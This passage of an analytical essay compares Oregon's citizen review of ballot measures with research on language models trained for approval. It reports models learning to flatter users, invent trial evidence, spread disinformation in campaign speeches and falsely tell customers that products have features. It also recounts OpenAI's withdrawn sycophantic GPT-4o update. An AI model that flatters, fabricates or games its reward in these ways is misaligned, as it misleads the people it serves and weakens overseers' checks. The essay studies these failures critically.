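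Awareness among likely voters reached 51 per cent in 2012, and at least two thirds of those who read a statement found it helpful. That year the researchers tested knowledge of Measure 85, which directed certain corporate tax refunds to schools. Online respondents answered ten factual questions after reading different material from the pamphlet, and those who had read the panel's statement showed substantial gains in knowledge. Gastil thinks the review makes voters' beliefs more accurate, but doubts that anyone could independently establish whether their votes are better.

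### What a panel can uncover

Slanted wording is the easiest problem for a citizen panel to expose. Panel members spend days studying the measure and hearing from people who oppose it, so a flattering title has little influence on them. Voters then receive the panel's own description in the same pamphlet as the official one.

Deferred costs are harder, because someone must first estimate them. The state did so for Measure 73, projecting a cost of $1.4 million in the first year and $18 million to $29 million a year after five years. A voter skimming the pamphlet might notice only the first figure, but a panel has time to ask why the cost rises and what the state would have to cut.

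A panel depends on its witnesses to explain provisions that voters can't evaluate. The lead opponents of Measure 73 represented criminal defence lawyers, who knew how sentencing rules work in practice. In 2008 no witness could have given a Swiss panel the missing cost figure, but the panel could have told voters that the figure was missing. A clause that no panelist or witness thinks to ask about would still get past the panel, and a drafter that knew what it was hiding would try to write such a clause.

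The panels are also few, with two in 2010 and two in 2012. By law, the commission that runs them is supposed to choose measures that change the constitution or have a large effect on the state budget. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a drafter could avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into several small ones.

### Money and survival

Oregon established the review in law but gave it no public money. Donors have paid for it, including Democracy Fund Voice, whose *Citizens’ Initiative Review* page lists a grant of $250,000 in 2015. The two campaigns over California's Proposition 7, by comparison, spent almost $40 million. The organisers have had trouble raising even the smaller sums, and Puthenpurayil adds that interest groups that regularly sponsor initiatives have been unwelcoming.

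Gastil reported in 2017 that the review had taken place in every even-numbered year since 2010. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished the commission, but state law still provides for both the commission and the panels. *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* (2026), a section of that law published by Counsel Stack, requires the commission to determine before each general election whether it has enough money to do its work.

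Oregon's citizen panels have also had fewer initiatives to review. The state's ballot had 18 initiatives in 2000, but only two in 2022 and two in 2024, according to OPB's *Citizen driven ballot measures could become more rare under proposals* (2025). In 2026 citizens filed 88 initiatives and none qualified, the first time none had since 1966, according to News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become playground political weirdness* (2026). A panel would have had no initiative to study that November, even with the money to meet.

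## Language models trained to win votes and change beliefs

A language model can try thousands of wordings on an audience and learn from every response, whereas officials who write a ballot title get one attempt and learn the result on polling day. Two recent experiments trained models this way. In one, models wrote campaign statements and learned from simulated votes. In the other, models argued criminal cases and learned from changes in a simulated juror's beliefs. Both experiments put models under strong pressure to win over their audience and tracked the accuracy of the models' text. However, neither had a model draft a policy, and the audiences were almost entirely other language models.

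### Campaign statements and simulated voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave a small open model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress and asked for a one-paragraph speech as compelling as possible but faithful to the biography. The model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated voters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read both, wrote their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the voters' written thoughts. They trained the models on 1,024 candidates and tested them on another 1,024, with each trained model competing against the original.

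A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the statements for disinformation and populist language. The results were:

| Model and training | Vote share against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation | Statements with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and thoughts | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
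| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, trained on winners | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, trained on winners and thoughts | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from two different models. The vote gain comes from Llama, in the last row. Both increases come from Qwen trained on winners alone, which gained only 2.4 points. In the Llama run that gained 4.9 points, disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent and populism by 8.5 per cent, so the abstract understates the rise in disinformation for that run and overstates the rise in populism.

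The percentages also make small changes look large. For Qwen, a 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation means about 71 statements out of 1,024 instead of 58. The change was in the same direction in all four training runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

El and Zou defined disinformation crudely, as any statement containing a number that was not in the biography. Correctly adding the year of a well-known event therefore counted, but a lie about a candidate's voting record did not unless it included a number. They defined populism as charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which human politicians often use. They count it as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other, but such a phrase need not mislead anyone about a fact.

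The voters were also odd. Each had a short character sketch, and the examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won more votes than before, and populist language rose by 19 per cent on average. Disinformation fell in one run and rose in three, with an average change of zero. This training therefore seems to increase populist language fairly dependably, while its effect on disinformation seems to depend on who is voting.

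El and Zou also trained the two models to write sales pitches and social media posts. With the original audience, the share of Qwen's posts containing unsupported numbers rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, even though its posts became more popular. In one of the sales runs, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, while its sales hardly changed. Training on approval can therefore improve accuracy, or reduce it without noticeably increasing sales.

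El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same result as with simulated customers. What appeals to a simulated customer can therefore appeal to a real one, at least for electronics. El and Zou did not run this test for votes, and they note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

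The experiment was less favourable to voters than a policy vote would be in one respect. The candidates' records were fixed, so a model could win extra votes only through framing, whereas a policy drafter can also win them by improving the policy.

### Old trials and a juror who can't check

It is hard to tell whether a campaign statement is false without a complete record of the facts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem by using criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Each of their 1,221 cases came with a fixed list of evidence. A model acting as prosecutor was given the list and argued for conviction over three rounds. After each round, a larger model acting as juror, without access to the list, gave a probability that the defendant was guilty.

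The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Its instructions were to be honest about what it presented, but the reward included nothing for honesty.

Some jurors started at a 0.5 probability of guilt, and others, described as stubborn, started at 0.1. Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models, Qwen3-4B, raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.49 on average. After 100 training steps, it raised it by 0.86, where the maximum possible was 0.9. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, went from 0.37 to 0.86. A juror who began by presuming innocence ended up about 96 per cent sure of guilt, on average across all the test cases. The juror's answer then carried very little information about the case, because it was nearly the same whatever the evidence.

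Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained model cited surveillance video from a public house, although the collection's records from that court end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. The trained models also made up more claims when they acted as a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

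The prosecutor invented evidence more often after training with jurors who were harder to persuade. It did so in 73 per cent of trials after training with neutral jurors, and in nearly all trials after training with stubborn ones. Bayesian persuasion, in which the persuader cannot distort the evidence, gives the opposite result. Voters who simply demand more convincing arguments may not benefit if the drafter can make things up.

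However, the juror was unusually easy to deceive, because it was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and no defence lawyer responded. In a real referendum, opponents and journalists could expose at least the more obvious fabrications. If this lost the drafter votes, it would have less reason to make things up.

### Scoring the strategies

Wei and colleagues listed 42 persuasion strategies, of which they considered 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned. The misaligned strategies either distort the facts or put improper pressure on the juror. A judge model read each transcript and marked which strategies it contained. To count fabrications, the judge model compared the argument with the numbered evidence and listed each specific claim missing from the evidence. On average, training on belief alone increased the number of different misaligned strategies per trial by more than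 25 per cent.

Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95 per cent of them. Many of the strategies rarely occur, so some agreement is expected by chance, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was still high at 0.81. The students may have been more inclined to agree because they were reviewing the judge's answers rather than judging the transcripts independently.

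Wei and colleagues also examined which strategies the reward favoured, using 8,800 transcripts. Because a strong case is easier to win with any strategy, they first removed the average effects of the case, the model and the instructions. Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief. Several acceptable strategies, including ordinary logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts. Honest arguments could therefore earn a good reward, but the training did not reward honesty itself.

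### Deception or honest error

A model that invents evidence might be able to recognise the claim as false, or it might have lost track of what the evidence contains. To separate deception from error, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the prosecutor models whether each accurately described the case. They asked once outside the trial and once during it, when a judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

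Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false than earlier ones, so the fabrications had become more blatant. Yet the longer the models had trained, the worse they judged any given set of claims. They also made more mistakes when they answered in the prosecutor's role. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was honest error, because the models often failed to recognise their own fabrications even outside the trial.

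The answers given during the trial are harder to interpret, because a model that labels its own fabrication true might be mistaken or might still be arguing its case. The answers given outside the trial are better evidence of error, though a model trained to persuade might carry some of that behaviour into any conversation.

The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding how to vote, since the claim is false either way, but it matters more to anyone overseeing the drafter. An official might try to catch false claims by asking the drafter which of its statements the record supports. In this experiment, that check became less reliable with more training, while fabrication increased.

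### Real people

People may be harder to fool than a model juror, and experiments on them suggest a milder trade-off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models and measured their opinions before and after. They used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They then had Llama models write at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

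Selecting the most persuasive of a model's candidate replies applies the search for the most popular draft to real opinions. It moved people's opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the same procedure added only about 0.6 points of persuasion, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

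Differences in the developers' own training had larger effects. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they could not tell whether one change caused the other. They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of all the factors they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the experiments.

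The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was, and the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. Falsehood itself may not persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A drafter's accuracy could therefore decline even if voters never rewarded a lie. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor, by contrast, had a short list of evidence and would soon run out of true things to add.

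People also seem poor at noticing the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human speakers. Whether voters receive accurate claims therefore depends mainly on who builds and runs the model.

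The human speakers in that experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages. This matters for citizen review because a ballot title or summary is short and voters can't ask it questions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. A drafter that could talk to each voter would have considerably more influence than one that only wrote the pamphlet.

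Five to ten months after the debater experiment, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a referendum, which records opinions on a single day. A drafter could concentrate its persuasion in the week before the vote, and the law would still be in force after its supporters had returned to their earlier views.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions and donate money, but the effects on people's attitudes did not correlate with the effects on what they did. A model that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act on them, so none of these opinion-scale figures converts directly into a share of the vote.

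*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that AI-written messages can win support for proposed policies. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, such messages moved support for policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference, although nearly 95 per cent of those readers believed the label. People do seem to be less persuaded by a model they see as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Voters might therefore gain more from learning who set the drafter's goals than from learning that the drafter is an AI.

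### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were allowed and which were forbidden. Before training on the juror's beliefs, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger one. Adding 614 example transcripts without misaligned strategies usually helped more. The best result was a 45 per cent reduction in the smaller model, with examples written by the more capable GPT-5.4-mini.

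Most of the improvement disappeared once training on belief began, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the others. In some transcripts, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway.

A penalty in the reward worked much better. Each misaligned strategy that the judge model found lowered the prosecutor's reward by 0.3. The stubborn juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, so three such strategies cancelled out the largest possible gain. After 200 steps, models with the guidance and the penalty used less than half as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts, the kind of fault that matters most in a policy draft.

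Making the prosecutor more honest reduced its success. With guidance and the penalty, the shift in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training, compared with 76 per cent in the smaller model and 132 per cent in the larger one when only belief was rewarded. Combining the guidance, the examples from GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty gave the best compromise. Misaligned strategies fell by 72 per cent in the smaller model and 61 per cent in the larger one, while the shift in belief grew by 31 and 49 per cent.

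Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor to tell real evidence from invented evidence, and it became almost perfect at this. But it used about as many misaligned strategies as a model without the extra training, because it was still rewarded for whatever swayed the juror. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies without making the model much better at recognising fabrication. If a drafter's reward depends only on approval, teaching it to recognise false claims may therefore do little to stop it from making them.

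The penalty makes the judge model's verdict another target, so a drafter could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest. The students' review is somewhat reassuring because it included transcripts from models trained with the penalty. But the review was small, and longer or more intensive training might exploit weaknesses in the judge that 200 steps did not.

OpenAI's service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the election task. They could still train Qwen and Llama on their university's computers, where each run took an hour or two on a single processor. A company's refusal therefore protects voters only from drafters who depend on that company's models.

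The penalty also needs a record that the judge can check each claim against. For a policy, a city could supply the draft text, the budget and any published cost estimates, and penalise statements that contradict them. That would catch a false figure for the water bill but not "flexible scheduling of capital works", because that description is literally true.

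## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

The campaign speeches and the Old Bailey trials were laboratory exercises with mostly simulated audiences. OpenAI met a similar problem with real people in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company explained what had gone wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* a few days later, and in more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

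OpenAI trains its models by combining several reward signals, each with its own weight, that measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of users and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

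A small shift in the reward weights can be enough to teach a model to flatter users. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction at 0.6 and a flattering answer at 0.4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.3 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the reward, the correction scores higher overall, at 0.54 to 0.48. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.52 to 0.51, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

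The new model reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

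### The tests that approved it

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
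| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | – | None in the release process |

The trial also included other candidate versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the winning version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to the good result from its users than to the warning from its own experts, which it later called the wrong decision.

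Users liked the model in the trial but complained about it after the launch. One reason may be that the trial averaged over everyone who took part, while the complaints came from the most vocal users. The average user may still have liked the model when OpenAI withdrew it. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer, and praise that is pleasant once can seem tiresome or suspicious after a week.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a fairly simple test for sycophancy. Researchers ask each question twice, once plainly and once with a user's wrong answer attached, and count how often adding the user's opinion turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. However, the two-question design needs questions with a right answer, and much of the trouble in April concerned anger, self-doubt and business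 ideas.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, it said it would change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, which would help only if people grow tired of flattery.

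### Where sycophancy comes from

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced part of the problem to people's ratings of answers. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then estimated which features predicted the answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

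They also collected 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 ranked a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually ranked a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it ranked the flattering answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

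Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two kinds of sycophancy less common, but using it for reinforcement learning made two kinds more common. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

A year earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had measured what happens under heavier optimization. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimized a language model against them. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which represented true quality, rose and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, true quality followed this formula:

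quality = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

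Because d grows very slowly with n, quality can decline slowly as n increases. If quality peaked at the best of 1,000 answers, the formula implies that the whole gain would disappear only at around 50 billion. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, because each step builds on the previous one. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results.

In this experiment the large model's judgement was correct by definition, so all of the damage came from errors in predicting it. With the April update, even a perfect prediction of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have rewarded flattery, because users liked the flattering answers.

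With an imperfect reward, quality may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout or fall from the start, as in the numerical model. For example, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selection does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that quality may also fall and then recover.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy fell early in its training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its accuracy on test questions dropped from 50 to 33 per cent while its reward rose. In a larger test, the trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than before training. It also cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote longer answers. Most voters would probably take these as signs of care in a draft law.

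The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback can slow such a decline, though each round helps less than the last.

### When people rate answers to their own questions

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition much like the one for the most popular draft in the numerical model. Light optimization makes a model more sycophantic if, among its usual answers, those that endorse the user's mistake tend to earn higher rewards. Under heavy optimization, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can have the same effect, even if corrections earn higher rewards on average.

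They tested this on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, which may help explain the mixed results Sharma and colleagues found.

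Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answers. Someone who holds a misconception is likely to reward an answer that repeats it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who asked the questions. Similarly, the people who vote on a draft in a referendum are the ones whose beliefs it flatters.

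The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Researchers at Meta compared three sets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). In Anthropic's data, paid workers acting as users preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. The gap was slightly smaller on Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and only 1.5 percentage points in a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

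But when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Anthropic's workers favoured it by 3.4 points, and people in the five-country data slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. This fits the idea that people are more lenient about their own mistakes, though the three datasets also differ in other ways.

Models can also become sycophantic without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading rules for admirable qualities such as supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The team trained a small model on rules for 20 such qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the rules favoured the opposite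 qualities. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that models can pick up sycophancy from seemingly neutral examples written by other models.

### What flattery does to its users

Personal disputes often have no agreed right answer, so researchers have compared models with human advisers instead. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In their 2025 preprint, they tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51 per cent of cases on average. Reddit's verdicts aren't always right, but this is a high rate of disagreement.

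In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who used the sycophantic version were afterwards more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these results.

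This is close to a direct observation of approval rising while benefit falls, but nobody could check who had been at fault in these conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. Their ratings of the model could not have been used to tell them apart from participants who were wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a slower harm to people's dealings with one another, which a rating given straight after a chat would also not measure.

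Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, about 3,300 messages designed to invite flattery. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across the models, so current training methods don't inevitably produce heavy sycophancy. However, the messages were synthetic, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

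Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent for those who seemed most open to it.

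### Training sycophancy out

An early remedy was to teach models that a statement's truth doesn't depend on who believes it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) did this with training examples built from public language tasks. After this training, sufficiently large models no longer agreed with users who got simple additions wrong.

It is harder to establish whether such a lesson carries over to other kinds of pressure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) removed a small part of a model's network that seemed to be involved in sycophancy. On questions not used to choose that part, the sycophancy rate fell from 53.8 to 29.0 per cent. When users challenged an answer, the rate fell from 38.1 to 14.8 per cent. When users said which answer they wanted, it fell from 82.6 to 56.4 per cent, though a firm instruction not to be sycophantic did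 better, at 46.0 per cent. The improvement therefore carried over, but the model still gave way more than half the time when users said which answer they wanted.

Detecting sycophancy carried over less well. The same researchers trained a detector on the model's internal activity. It worked on new questions and rewordings, but under new kinds of pressure it did no better than chance unless they reset its threshold. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but it needs a reliable detector, so the failure under new kinds of pressure is a problem for it. They also have not tested the penalty in a full training run.

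Reducing sycophancy can also conflict with commercial goals. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also rather sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but the company wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it in August, flattered people less, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

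### A drafter judged by satisfaction polls

A city could easily judge an AI drafter by satisfaction polls, which are cheaper and quicker than votes. This would reward the drafter for flattering residents' beliefs about the problem as well as their hopes for a solution. Suppose most residents blame their high water bills on overpaid managers, when most of the money is spent on old pipes. A salary cap that saves each household 2 euros a year would poll well, but a plan to replace the pipes would poll badly, partly because the drafter would first have to tell residents that they were wrong about the cause.

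If the drafter also wrote a separate explanation for each household, using what the city knew about the people living there, it would probably agree with the residents even more. It would be least likely to raise an objection with those who were least willing to hear it.

The city could add other measures to the reward, such as an engineer's assessment of the pipes, but the weights would matter as much as they did in OpenAI's training. It could also have experts read each draft before release. Like OpenAI's testers, the experts would have a vague objection to something the public had already said it liked, and officials would need a rule that let them act on that objection.

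The city would also recover more slowly. OpenAI noticed the fault within two days because the flattery was obvious, and it could restore the old model in another day because it still had a copy. The city's residents would learn about the pipes when they burst, and restoring an earlier version of the law would not repair them.

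## Experiments with AI advice rated before it can be checked

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they act on it. Someone who asks which television to buy presses the thumbs-up button before the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared an adviser trained on early ratings like these with one trained on hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing how the advice turned out.

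### A shopping adviser

In their main experiment, a language model advises customers in an online shop that offers three products of one kind, such as televisions. The customer needs a particular feature, say 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the lowest price. Only the adviser can see the list of features, so the customer has to ask about them before buying or leaving. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, compared conversations from two shops and picked the one with better service. The researchers trained the adviser on 10,000 of these choices. In the hindsight version, the customer judged which shop's service was better only after finding out whether the purchase had the required feature.

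A customer who bought nothing scored a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature scored −1. If the purchase had the feature, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

As training on early ratings went on, customers' satisfaction rose and their utility fell. After training, one adviser based on Llama-2-7B left customers with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. Utility falls below zero only when a customer buys a product without the required feature, so at least 71 per cent of customers must have done so.

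With hindsight feedback, average utility was 0.18 and satisfaction 0.41. A shop that compared the two advisers by satisfaction would have kept the harmful one. Advisers for restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern. The damage also extended to a test of spotting false answers to questions, where another model's accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent after training on early ratings but was 58 per cent after training with hindsight feedback.

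A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at what the adviser claimed about the cheapest product. When that product lacked the feature, the adviser claimed the feature was present 11.8 per cent of the time before RLHF and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the list didn't mention the feature, and the adviser couldn't know, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The model's beliefs, which the researchers estimated with separate multiple-choice questions, changed much less than its claims. Questioning the model outside its sales role might therefore expose some of its false claims, though the same kind of check became less reliable with training in the Old Bailey experiment.

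### Human customers

Two hundred people then played the customer in ten of the shopping scenarios. Each asked one adviser for information, received prewritten answers and decided whether to buy. They rated the adviser immediately, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Adviser trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
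|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Both advisers received almost the same first ratings. For the adviser trained on early ratings, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers did.

The purchases were imaginary, though, and the session took about five minutes. Participants learned the outcome almost at once, and it had one obvious cause. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a similar gap in a longer experiment in a different setting. An AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations, but after a month it had not improved their psychological and social health.

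### Why later ratings help

An early rating depends on what the customer expects, so the adviser can earn a better one by making the customer more optimistic about a bad television. Once the customer knows whether the television has 8K resolution, false optimism no longer helps, and the adviser has to get the customer to choose a better product.

Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far hindsight can mislead if it covers only part of the future. Suppose a policy's effect in any year lies within a range of width R, and people value each year's effects at γ times those of the year before. If raters see the first n years, the difference they observe between two policies is off by at most

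γⁿR / (1 − γ)

The largest possible difference over all time is R/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.95, five years of results can leave out up to 77 per cent of that, and 15 years up to 46 per cent. Most policies will be far from this worst case, but a drafter that postpones costs brings its policies closer to it.

A rater who has seen how one choice turned out can also remain unaware of the alternatives. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $770 and $950, but an adviser trained with hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and could then confirm that it had the right racks, but not that the cheaper machine had them too. Citizens who rate a law after ten years are in much the same position, because they have not lived under the alternatives.

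### When the adviser predicts the outcome

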